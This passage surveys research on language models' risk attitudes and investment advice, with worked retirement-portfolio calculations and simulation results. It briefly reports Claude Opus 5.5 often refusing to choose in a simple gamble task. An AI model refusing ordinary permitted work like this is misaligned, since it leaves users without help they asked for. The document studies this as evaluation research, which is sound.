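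However, the large models overestimated it too when they forecast five periods ahead, and again when the prompt gave them the form of the equation, which should have helped. Whether they showed this bias in beliefs therefore depended on the version of the task.

In another task, the same six models looked at price charts of 1,000 real stocks. For each stock, they decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest and put the rest in a safe account. People invest more when the returns in the eye-catching parts of a chart are high. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models followed this human pattern more than the smaller ones. But on one of their two measures, only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more in stocks with high returns in those parts of the chart, and the net effect for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro was near zero or slightly negative.

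The amounts invested matter more for an AI adviser, and model size affected them differently across families. After statistical controls, Claude 3 Opus put about 16 percentage points less of its money into stocks than Claude 3 Haiku did, and GPT-4 put in about 9 points less than GPT-4o. But Gemini 1.5 Pro put in 7 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Instructions did little to correct the biases. Asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, averaged over the twelve models. Adding a four-step method for calculating expected utility brought no further gain. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, and asking the models to avoid the mistakes it described, lowered the share of rational answers to the three questions about prospect theory by about 29 points. Perhaps the models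 imitated the human behaviour it described. A bank that writes "do not be loss-averse" into its chatbot's instructions would need to check that this doesn't make the chatbot more loss-averse.

### Newer generations

The drift towards human-like preferences doesn't seem to have lasted, since the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study closely followed average payoffs. Comparisons between paired open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key cause of this behaviour, and a developer can add such training without changing the family's name.

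Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tracked one family over a longer period. They gave fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 9.5, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The smaller models changed less steadily. The mini version of GPT-4.1 was slightly risk-seeking, at 10.02, although the full version was clearly risk-averse. The smallest models, called "nano", became more cautious, falling from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of neutral.

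Newer models also gave steadier answers. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes happened because newer models calculate the average payoff, which is the same however someone words the question. In support of this, older models came closer to neutral when they could reason in writing or see all the options together.

A forecast based only on OpenAI's models would have been wrong about Anthropic's. The value Claude Opus 5 placed on the gamble moved by as much as 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved under any change of wording or layout. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse than Opus 5 and often refused to choose.

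Neutrality at small stakes didn't always carry over to large ones either. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a gamble that paid either half or one and a half times its average payoff, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the average to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, that discount rose from 10% to 24%. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to neutral throughout.

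Neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol suits a client with $100,000 and a γ of 2 better at every stake. The gamble between $5 million and $15 million is worth about $7.5 million to this client. Claude Sonnet 5 values it at $7.6 million, while GPT-5.6 Sol's value of $9.2 million is far too high and would mean turning down a sure $8 million that the client should take. At the $10 end, GPT-5.6 Sol is closer. The client should give up a small fraction of a cent to avoid the gamble, while GPT-5.6 Sol gives up nothing and Claude Sonnet 5 would give up a dollar.

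Some models also chose differently depending on who would benefit. Claude Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 when it chose for itself and at 7.98 when it chose for a person. Moonshot's Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 belong to the same family and generation, so it would be too broad to say even that Claude 5 models are more careful with other people's money.

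### Training on human values

Training that has nothing to do with money can change how a model handles it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave 30 models $10 and asked how much they would bet on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it all. Average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. The researchers then fine-tuned (trained further) a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on exchanges contrasting harmless, helpful and honest replies with bad ones. They used about 180 exchanges and kept a quarter for testing. After the training, the model's average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82, and it called itself risk-averse about 98% of the time. Training for harmlessness alone or helpfulness alone lowered the stake only to about $5.

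Ouyang and colleagues warn that such training could lead to severe underinvestment. The bet is weak evidence for this, because it pays nothing on average, so a risk-averse investor should stake nothing on it. By that standard, the training improved the model. In a more persuasive test, the models used past returns to divide money between a fund tracking the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies) and ten-year US government bonds. With figures from recessions, the original model put 43% into stocks and the retrained one 4%. With figures from other periods, they put in 54% and 35%. The second gap probably matters more, because recession figures would make almost anyone cautious. Even with instructions to seek risk, the retrained model invested the least.

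The experiment used one small model and very little data, so the effects may differ in size in commercial models. It gives some support to Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human feedback, because training on human values altered the model's preferences. But the training made the model generally cautious, whereas the human-like answers in Bini and colleagues' study included gambling to avoid a loss.

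*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) showed that developers can also use fine-tuning to set a model's risk attitude on purpose. All twelve models in the study were risk-averse in a portfolio task, though to different degrees, and their preferences shifted with the prompt. If a bank fine-tunes a model it has bought, earlier findings about that model's attitude to risk may no longer apply, even though its name hasn't changed.

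### Pictures that changed the choice

The split between beliefs and preferences can also appear within one conversation. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either gains or loses $10. A good stock gains three times in four and a bad one gains once in four. The model didn't know which kind it had, but it saw the result of every round. If p is the probability that the stock is good, then

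average payoff of the stock = 10p − 5

The stock beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. From even odds, one gain raises the correct p to only 0.75, but two in a row raise it to 0.9.

Before each choice, the models looked at a picture, such as a smiling or a crying basketball player, and described the memories it brought to mind. Zheng told them that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment, but they still bought the stock more often after cheerful ones. When the pictures were ranked from gloomiest to most cheerful and divided into tenths, the buying rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points per tenth, which Zheng scales up to 16.8 points over the full range. The models' stated probabilities hardly changed, and averaged 49% when the correct average was 50%, so an auditor who tested only the probabilities would have found almost nothing wrong.

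The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models, and Zheng obtained similar results with one older Claude model and one older Gemini model. The separation between the models' probabilities and their choices depends partly on the order of the questions, because the probabilities also shifted slightly when Zheng asked for them straight after the picture. Even without pictures, the models' choices differed widely from what their own probabilities implied, so the pictures added to an existing fault.

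Irrelevant training text had a similar effect. Zheng fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews later bought the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. A company that fine-tunes its chatbot on customer complaints might shift its investment advice without meaning to.

### Default investors, and the advice that follows

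If a user gives no details, a model has to assume some kind of investor. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three models to suppose they were individual investors and gave each one the American broker Charles Schwab's client questionnaire 100 times. On the questionnaire's scale of willingness to take risk, GPT-4o averaged 24.68, Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.00 and Llama 3.1 70B 19.68. GPT-4o counted as moderately aggressive and the other two as moderate. Gemini gave the same profile in all 100 runs, while GPT-4o varied the most.

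All three models' scores rose from roughly 10 with a risk-averse persona to between 34 and 39 with a risk-seeking one. But the same personas affected other answers differently in each model. GPT-4o planned to invest for longer as a risk-seeker than as a risk-averse person, Gemini for a much shorter time, and Llama for about as long. The default is therefore easy to override, but the phrase "I'm happy to take risks" may also change other assumptions, in ways that depend on the model.

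Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found some reason to take seriously the scores a model gets when it fills in a form as if it were a client, even though this isn't giving advice. They tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and analysed the 29 that were capable and consistent enough. The models answered survey questions, such as how likely they would be to take a skydiving class, chose between gambles and sure sums, and replied to real people's dilemmas, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Another model judged which replies were riskier.

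The survey scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, even though the survey asked about activities a language model can't do, such as skydiving. Choices between gambles didn't predict the advice, although the prompt presented them as requests for advice. Part of the reason is that many models simply picked the small gamble with the higher average payoff, which hid differences that appeared elsewhere. Gambles with stakes of $1,000 or more did show differences between the models, but these still didn't predict their advice. Most Claude models looked fairly bold on the survey and fairly cautious on the large gambles, so whether Claude appears risk-averse depends on the test.

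A model recommended the riskier option about 5 percentage points more often for each extra point on the seven-point survey scale. The attitudes of the people who wrote the dilemmas had no detectable effect, though the writers may not have revealed them. A cautious person and a bold one who described the same problem could expect much the same advice.

### What carries over to the next version

A claim about a bias has to specify the model's exact version and size, the task, the role (whether it chose for itself or advised someone else), the prompt and the date. "GPT is risk-averse" is too vague to check, but another researcher could check the claim that GPT-4.1, choosing for itself between a sure sum and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens in a 2026 test.

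A model's size is hard to report because many developers keep it secret. Bini and colleagues relied on unofficial estimates for several models, and treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 without a figure for its size. The date matters because, as Ouyang and colleagues noted, OpenAI can revise a model significantly within a single generation.

A bank choosing a model, or its regulator, can still learn something from earlier versions. Basic competence seems to carry over best. Newer models have generally become better at judging probabilities, and all twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested rejected dominated options. The bank can reasonably expect the next version to reject them too, and can confirm this with a short test.

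The direction of a bias is much less predictable. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated its experiments on newer models from the same families and found that they rated algorithms above human experts more often than the earlier models had, and behaved noticeably differently overall. A bias of this kind could affect whether a chatbot sends someone to a human adviser or to an automated service. A regulator can use an old finding like this to decide what to test again, but not as evidence that the new version has or lacks the bias.

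Biases that many model families share are worth testing for in every new model. Two candidates are a dislike of unknown odds and the gender gap in advice that researchers have measured across 33 models.

The relation between two tests may also outlast any one model's score. Fish and colleagues applied the link between survey answers and advice that they had found in 29 models to five newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The link held loosely in the new models. A buyer could use such a survey as a cheap first screen for unusually bold or cautious advice, then test the advice itself with the prompt that customers will encounter. Repeating the tests needn't be expensive, since asking all sixteen of Bini and colleagues' questions 100 times each produces 1,600 short answers per model.

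## Retirement saving: when the same advice helps one person and harms another

Suppose an AI adviser tells every user to keep 40% of their savings in stocks and the rest in something safe. The advice has no noise and is exactly right for some users, but others lose by following it. Their loss can be roughly estimated with a formula that the economist Robert Merton published in 1969.

### What 40% for everyone would cost

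Let μ be the average yearly return on stocks, r the return on a safe asset, and σ the volatility of stocks, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly returns. To a client who keeps a share w of their savings in stocks, the portfolio is worth as much as a certain yearly return of

r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w²

The last term is a deduction for risk. *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* (2021) describes it as pessimistic planning, in which the investor acts as if returns were certain but lower, and assumes even lower returns when γ is higher or the portfolio is riskier.

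Each extra point in stocks adds the same amount to the average return, but the deduction grows with the square of the share and eventually outweighs the gain. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* derives the best share from this trade-off:

w* = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

A client who holds some other share loses the equivalent of ½γσ²(w − w*)² a year.

The table shows how the 40% advice affects three clients who differ only in risk aversion, if stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than the safe asset (the equity premium) and have a volatility of 18%. The middle columns give the yearly gain over the safe return, after the deduction for risk.

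| Client's γ | Best equity share | Gain at best share | Gain at 40% | Yearly cost of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82% | 1.65% | 1.21% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.82% | 0.82% | almost nothing |
| 8 | 15% | 0.31% | −0.47% | 0.78% |

A loss of 0.43% a year compounds to about 12% over thirty years. The bold client would do equally well by giving away $12,000 of a $100,000 pot at the start and investing the rest with the right share in stocks. The cautious client loses about 21% over the same period, and would be better off with no stocks than with 40% in stocks.

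These two clients are fairly extreme. In the experience of the investment firm Elm Wealth (2025), most affluent investors have a γ between 2 and 3. Someone with a γ of 2 would accept a coin toss that could cut their wealth by 20% only if it could also raise their wealth by at least 33%. Someone with a γ of 3 would need a possible gain of about 50%. By the same calculation, someone with a γ of 8 would refuse to risk 20% of their wealth on a coin toss, however large the prize.

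The cost also rises with the square of the error. With γ = 3, being 10 points away from the best share costs about 0.05% a year, and being 20 points away costs about 0.19%. An adviser that leans a few points toward caution therefore does little damage to a client whose share would otherwise be right.

The best stock share depends partly on the future equity premium, which nobody knows. For γ = 3, each additional percentage point of premium raises the best share by about 10 percentage points. *Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025) uses premiums of 2% to 4%, although American stocks had earned a premium of 6.5% on the same logarithmic measure since 1926. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether an adviser's 40% is too high or too low for the same client, but they would still agree that it can't suit all three clients in the table.

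Pension schemes have long faced a similar problem, because they often put many savers into one portfolio. In *How suboptimal are linear sharing rules?*, Jensen and Nielsen (2016) found that two investors who must share a portfolio can lose significantly if their attitudes to risk differ. Part of the loss comes from the portfolio itself and part from the rule for dividing the proceeds. A chatbot has no such constraint, since it can give each user different advice.

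### Future earnings as an asset

Ross and colleagues gave retirement as an example of a goal that requires more risk aversion. The formula doesn't directly support this, because it includes neither the goal nor the number of years until the client needs the money. Elm Wealth (2024) explains that under Merton's assumptions, the best share is the same for every investment horizon. Those assumptions include constant rebalancing, which means continually buying and selling to hold the share steady, and they leave out the salary that most savers have.

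Life-cycle theory starts from the idea that an extra $1,000 matters more in a lean year than in a rich one, so people should save when their pay is high and draw on savings when it is low. It also treats future pay as part of a person's wealth. A young worker may have little in the bank but several hundred thousand dollars in earnings still to come. If that pay doesn't rise and fall with the stock market, it works much like a large holding of bonds. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate that the correlation between pay and the stock market is close to zero for the average American household.

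Let W be the client's savings and H the value today of their future earnings. The client should have a share w* of the total, W + H, in stocks, but can only buy stocks with W. The best share of savings is therefore

w* × (1 + H/W)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%.

Two people have a γ of 3 and want a comfortable retirement. The first is 30, with $50,000 saved and future earnings worth $800,000 today. Under the formula, this person should hold about $350,000 in stocks, far more than they have saved, so all $50,000 should go into stocks. The second is 64, with $500,000 saved and one year of work left at $60,000. This person should hold about $230,000 in stocks, or 46% of savings. An adviser that recommends 40% to everyone is nearly right for the older saver but 60 percentage points too low for the younger one.

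If the older saver also has a state pension worth $300,000 today, the best equity share rises to 71%. A study of retirement funds by the US-based Society of Actuaries likewise found that Social Security acts as a relatively safe asset and raises the best equity share after retirement.

Age matters here mainly because older people tend to have fewer earnings ahead of them and more savings. The trade publication Investment Officer describes a couple for whom the method in *Practical Finance* recommends well over 76% in stocks, compared with 50% under a rule based on age. If the same couple had $800,000 invested, the method would recommend 53%.

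Future pay is uncertain, so it should count for less than its face value. To work out how much less, Choi and colleagues used a computer to find the best share of savings to hold in stocks under 5,103 combinations of risk aversion, pay, pensions and returns, then found simple formulas for discounting future pay that came close to those solutions. Compared with perfect choices, following their method costs a 22-year-old the equivalent of 0.06% of lifetime spending on average. The popular rule of holding 100 minus your age in stocks costs 2.00%, and a constant 60% costs 3.75%. These averages weight every combination equally, with risk aversion (γ) running from 4 to 10, so they don't describe any actual population.

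The claim about retirement does hold for some savers. Suppose the 64-year-old has no pension and needs $400,000 of the $500,000 to cover bills that can't be cut. Only the remaining $100,000 can be put at risk, and 41% of that is about 8% of total savings. Someone whose pay follows the stock market, such as a broker on commission, should also hold less in stocks than the formula gives. In both cases the client's circumstances justify the caution, and their γ hasn't changed. An AI adviser that became more cautious whenever a user mentioned retirement would help the 64-year-old with fixed bills and harm the 30-year-old.

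### Questions in people's own words

Few users tell a chatbot their γ or the present value of their salary. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 American adults write three messages to a chatbot to find out what advice their questions would get. One message described their finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers dropped 48 people who failed a check for AI-written answers or didn't address the questions. The remaining 952 wrote 97 words on average across the three messages, and fewer than half mentioned any dollar amount.

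The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program picked a set of messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the personal details with those of the simulated person.
2. GPT-5.2 replied with up to 200 words of advice.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, turned the advice into dollar amounts for spending, safe assets, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as crypto and gold.
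4. The simulated person followed the advice exactly. Pay, employment and markets then changed at random, and the next year began.

In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested building an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, investing 15 to 25% of pay, and keeping a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 for spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for stock funds.

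The researchers compared the results with what the respondents actually did with their money, and with the best choices calculated by a life-cycle model for the same simulated people facing the same luck.

### What the advice got right

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Simulated people who followed the advice did much better by the standards of the theory. Virtually all of them had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, and from then on nearly all of them owned stocks. Individual stocks, crypto and the like made up only a few percent of their wealth. Their equity shares also fell from about the age of 45, as future earnings ran down. These are the average shares for people in work:

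| Age | Following the advice | Life-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% |

The match is close after 50 and poor before 30, but the poor match doesn't prove the advice harms young people. GPT-5.2 usually told them to build an emergency fund first, which keeps much of a small balance in cash. The 86% is also debatable, because in standard life-cycle models the best share of stocks for the young is very high unless the model includes complications such as a cost of entering the stock market.

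The advice also changed sensibly with what people wrote. Among otherwise similar simulated people, messages that mentioned inflation or recession led to a saving rate about 4 points higher and an equity share 2 points lower. Messages about hardship lowered the saving rate by about 10 points, which makes sense if the person needs the money now.

These benefits depend on following the advice every year for decades. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied it to the respondents' own finances only once, the share who owned stocks rose by 5 to 10 percentage points. The study also measures what would happen if people followed the advice, and many users presumably won't.

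### Where the advice went wrong

The advice in this study was too patient, whereas the 2024 experiments had raised the worry that models were too impatient. Choukhmane and colleagues searched for the preferences that would make the life-cycle model behave most like people following the advice. The best fit had an ordinary γ of 5.3 but valued next year's spending 3.4% *more* than this year's, which hardly anyone does. Simulated workers following the advice had $2.1 million on average in their early sixties, though lucky investors probably pull that average up, and they were still saving 7% of their pay.

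One possible defence of advising people to save too much is that they often save less than they are told to, so a target that is too high may bring them closer to the right amount. But a client who follows the advice exactly will go without things like holidays at 35 and have more money than they need at 65.

The underspending continued after retirement. More than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, consistent with the "4% rule" that many financial advisers use, while the life-cycle model's withdrawals were almost always higher. A 65-year-old retiree with $1 million in safe assets earning 2% a year after inflation could withdraw $40,000 a year and have about $360,000 left at 90, or withdraw about $51,000 a year and spend everything by then. The lower figure may suit someone who fears living to 100. Leaving an inheritance would be another reason to choose it, but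 few respondents mentioned wanting to leave one. The life-cycle model assumes that everyone dies by 90, which makes faster spending look safer than it is.

Round numbers were also common, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. A round number does little harm if it is close to the right one, but having so many suggests that GPT-5.2 often applied a rule of thumb instead of working out an answer for the person.

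The advice after a job loss is harder to defend. Income fell by roughly half, and so did recommended spending, although most of the simulated people had built up savings for this purpose. Unemployed people in their forties had average savings of $487,529, but under the advice they spent an average of $21,539, about as much as their income for the year. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell. Someone who expects a long search for work may want to economise, but few goals would justify halving spending when savings could cover about two decades at the reduced level.

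The advice also almost never included rebalancing. If a client has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by half, the share in stocks drifts from 60% to 69%. A client whose goals haven't changed should usually sell some stocks to return to 60%. GPT-5.2's advice tended to cover where new savings should go and leave existing ones alone, so the portfolios moved almost one for one with the market. An earlier study of real households found about half as much drift. With the premium and volatility assumed above, a client whose best share is 60% loses only about 0.03% a year at 69%. If years of good returns carried the share to 85%, the loss would be about 0.2% a year, and the client would be most exposed to a fall in stocks when their savings were largest.

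Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Both gave broadly the same good advice and made the same mistakes, including the excessive patience, the spending cuts after job loss and the drift.

### Better questions

The researchers' "academic" prompt reduced or removed some of these faults. It listed the person's age, job, income and holdings, set out assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as a financial adviser with academic training in life-cycle planning. With this prompt, round numbers became less common, retirees spent more, and spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The excessive patience disappeared, and the advice was now best fit by valuing next year's spending 1% less than this year's, but the model still failed to rebalance.

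Missing facts were only a small part of the problem. In a separate test, the researchers kept people's own messages and added the missing financial details. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 19%, but the response to job loss hardly changed. Much of the improvement with the academic prompt must therefore have come from its instructions, so GPT-5.2 could give better advice than it did by default.

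The comparison favoured the academic prompt, however, because it specified that the client had no wish to leave an inheritance and shared most of its assumptions with the life-cycle model used as the benchmark. Some of the extra spending in retirement may simply result from GPT-5.2 following an instruction. Even so, the default advice may harm a retiree who doesn't think to mention what the money is for. Most people won't write a page of assumptions before asking about their pension, but a bank could add one to its chatbot's instructions or have the chatbot ask about inheritance first.

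### Who gets which advice

Choukhmane and colleagues also ran the simulation with messages from one group of respondents at a time, keeping luck in jobs and markets the same, so the differences in average wealth at age 60 came entirely from the messages and the replies to them.

| Messages from | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
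| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions | People who got all five right | 4.1% lower | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower | Less saving |

The gaps amount to about $60,000, $46,000 and $100,000. The second and third weaken the hope that chatbots will help those who know least about money, although everyone in the simulations still ended up with far more than most people save on their own.

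To find out how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers took messages from the 83% of respondents whose messages didn't reveal their gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They could then compare men's and women's messages with the same label, and the same kinds of messages with different labels.

When a woman had written the message, the model's recommended change in the diversified equity share was 0.96 points lower that year, whatever the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the message. So about two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point gap came from differences in the messages and one-third from the model's response to the label. Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe accounts. The gap in individual stocks and crypto came entirely from the messages.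 When the labels gave race instead of gender, they had no detectable effect.

Vereckey applies the split to the gap in wealth, but the experiment doesn't support that. It measured one year's advice in response to an explicit gender label, while the wealth gap builds up over decades of advice, mostly given in response to messages without such a label. A chatbot might also infer a user's gender from subtler clues, or remember it from earlier conversations.

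No individual user could detect the effect of the label. When GPT-5.2 received the same message five times, the equity share it recommended typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about twelve times the size of the effect.

Whether it harms women is less clear. Choukhmane told Vereckey that advice should vary somewhat, because men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk, but that there is no accepted benchmark for how it should vary. Riskier pay could justify a lower equity share. A longer life is a weaker reason, since it mainly requires more savings, and the extra years of Social Security would, if anything, support a higher share. The model's advice may also reflect an assumption that women are more risk-averse. Even if that is true on average, it is a poor guide to any one woman's preferences, and the model could ask her instead.

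A gap in average wealth also overstates the harm, because a lower equity share brings smaller losses in bad years as well as smaller gains in good ones. Under the assumptions at the start of this section, a woman with a γ of 3 whose equity share is 3 points below the best share for her loses the equivalent of about 0.004% a year. If her share is already 20 points too low and falls by another 3, she loses a further 0.06% a year, or nearly 2% over thirty years.

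## Advice that follows one answer and neglects the rest of the client

GPT-5.2's retirement advice accounted sensibly for some facts, such as the client's age, but poorly for others, such as the savings an unemployed client could live on. Ross and Lo, two of the three researchers who called for immunity in 2024, have since measured how much each fact about a client affects a model's advice. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), they found that the amount GPT models put into stocks depended mostly on how clients described their own appetite for risk.

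### Testing the inputs instead of the portfolio

Many studies of AI advice compare the recommended portfolio with a supposedly better one. For example, King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, and that this caution could leave someone investing £100,000 up to £42,000 worse off after 20 years. That figure depends on how stocks perform over the period, and the comparison assumes that the professionals' portfolios suited their clients.

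Ross and Lo avoid both problems. They accept that reasonable advisers will disagree about the right portfolio, because it depends on disputed assumptions about returns and risk aversion. They claim only that the right rule for turning a client's circumstances into a portfolio, whatever it is, shouldn't depend on just one fact, which amounts to applying the missing-facts test to every fact at once.

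Even that modest claim depends on some theory. In Merton's formula, risk aversion (γ) is the only client characteristic that affects the best equity share for someone with no salary or pension, so an adviser that considered only risk aversion would be exactly right. Future earnings change this. The 30-year-old and the 64-year-old in the previous section both had a γ of 3, but their best equity shares were 100% and 46%.

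Ross and Lo generated 1,000 imaginary clients aged 25 to 75, with incomes from $15,000 to $920,000, savings from nothing to about $8 million, and up to five dependants. Each also had a stated risk tolerance (conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive or aggressive) and an investment timeline, from 1–5 years to more than 30. Among real people, these traits are correlated. If an adviser recommended fewer stocks to older clients, who also tend to be richer, it would be hard to tell whether age or wealth was the reason. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each trait's range into equal slices, draws from every slice and combines the draws at random. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

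Four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, received each client's profile and a list of 20 products, including savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, gold and cryptocurrency. Each model was prompted to act as an experienced financial adviser, divide the client's money among the products, and explain how the profile led to that choice.

To find out what drove the choices, Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven classes, such as stocks and cash, and fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation to each class from the facts about the client. This was either a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, or a form of linear regression, whichever predicted better on clients left out of the fitting. The fitted model shows how much each fact contributes to the predictions. If s is a fact's share of the total contribution, feature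 concentration is

FC = Σs²

With k facts, FC is 1/k if they all count equally and 1 if only one counts. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Suppose one fact has 88% of the weight and three others have 4% each:

FC = 0.88² + 3 × 0.04² = 0.774 + 0.005 ≈ 0.78

GPT-4o's score for stocks was 0.780. The simpler model predicted GPT-4o's stock allocations well (R² = 0.882, where 1 would be perfect). If it had predicted them poorly, we could learn little about GPT-4o from its weights.

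A high score doesn't always indicate a fault. GPT-4o's allocation to tax-advantaged accounts scored 0.704, mostly because it depended on whether the client was saving for education. The menu included a 529 plan, an American account for college costs, which is of little use to anyone without that goal. For stocks, by contrast, the score indicates that GPT-4o neglects facts such as income and age, which should matter under life-cycle theory.

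### What moved the GPT models' advice

Ross and Lo say that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the weight across most models, though their detailed results for stocks go slightly lower. The table shows these results and the average overlap between two clients' portfolios, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in stock advice | The same, with web search | Overlap between clients | The same, with web search |
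|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.4's advice drew on more of the client's profile. If risk tolerance has 55% of the weight and three other facts have 15% each, FC is about 0.37, less than half of GPT-4o's score. When deciding how much to keep in cash, GPT-5.4 gave the most weight, 30%, to the client's liquid assets, while GPT-4o gave 82% to risk tolerance.

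The web search test was somewhat artificial, because Ross and Lo had to make searching compulsory. The model never used the search tool when it was optional, and when encouraged, it searched for only 0.7% of clients. Compulsory searching spread GPT-4o's portfolios more widely, from the equivalent of about five equal holdings to between seven and eight, but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. These figures may overstate the gain in diversification, because the menu's S&P 500 fund and total stock market fund own many of the same shares.

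Searching also made different clients' portfolios more alike for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The overlap measure adds up the smaller of two clients' holdings in each product and divides by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in a stock fund and 40% in a bond fund, and another has the reverse, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Ross and Lo suggest that searching anchors the models to a common set of current products. The advice may therefore be less personal, but some convergence would be reasonable, since interest rates are the same for everyone and higher rates give many clients a reason to hold more cash.

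Varied portfolios also do not prove that a model has used the whole profile. GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped the least between clients, yet it relied most heavily on one answer.

Ross and Lo conclude that searching reduced this reliance only partly and unevenly. In GPT-4o's advice on cash, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42%. For stocks, they report that GPT-4o's feature concentration rose by 16%, which is inconsistent with the table, where the largest share fell from 88.2% to 80.8%. With a largest share of 80.8%, feature concentration can't be higher than about 0.69. The effect on GPT-4o's stock advice is therefore unclear.

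The explanations that came with the portfolios are a poor guide to what drove them, so a client who reads about their own debts in one can't tell whether the debts affected the recommendation. For 100 clients per model, Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the explanations written with and without searching. These two models mostly rated GPT-5.4's explanations as better with searching or equally good, and found that the GPT-5.4 models' explanations addressed each client's debts, taxes and available cash more when they searched. Yet the portfolios were more alike with searching than without it.

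### Willing to take a risk but unable to afford it

Risk tolerance is how much risk a client says they are willing to take, while risk capacity is how much loss their age, income, savings and time horizon allow them to bear. Ross and Lo point out that the legal standard of suitability requires an adviser to consider both, and argue that the models they tested based their advice almost entirely on tolerance.

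Suppose a self-employed builder has $40,000 saved, describes himself as an aggressive investor, and has a $36,000 tax bill due in ten months. An AI adviser that puts aggressive clients 80% into stocks would have him invest $32,000. If stocks then fell by 30%, he would have $30,400 left and be $5,600 short. He can afford to lose only $4,000, so to be safe against a 30% fall he can put at most

$4,000 / 0.30 ≈ $13,300

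into stocks, which is a third of his savings. To be safe against a fall of a half, the limit is 20%. Another builder with the same savings and the same attitude, but no tax bill, might reasonably hold the full 80%.

Capacity for loss is an upper limit here, so averaging it with risk tolerance doesn't work. The average of 80% and a third is about 57%, which would still leave the builder $2,800 short after a 30% fall.

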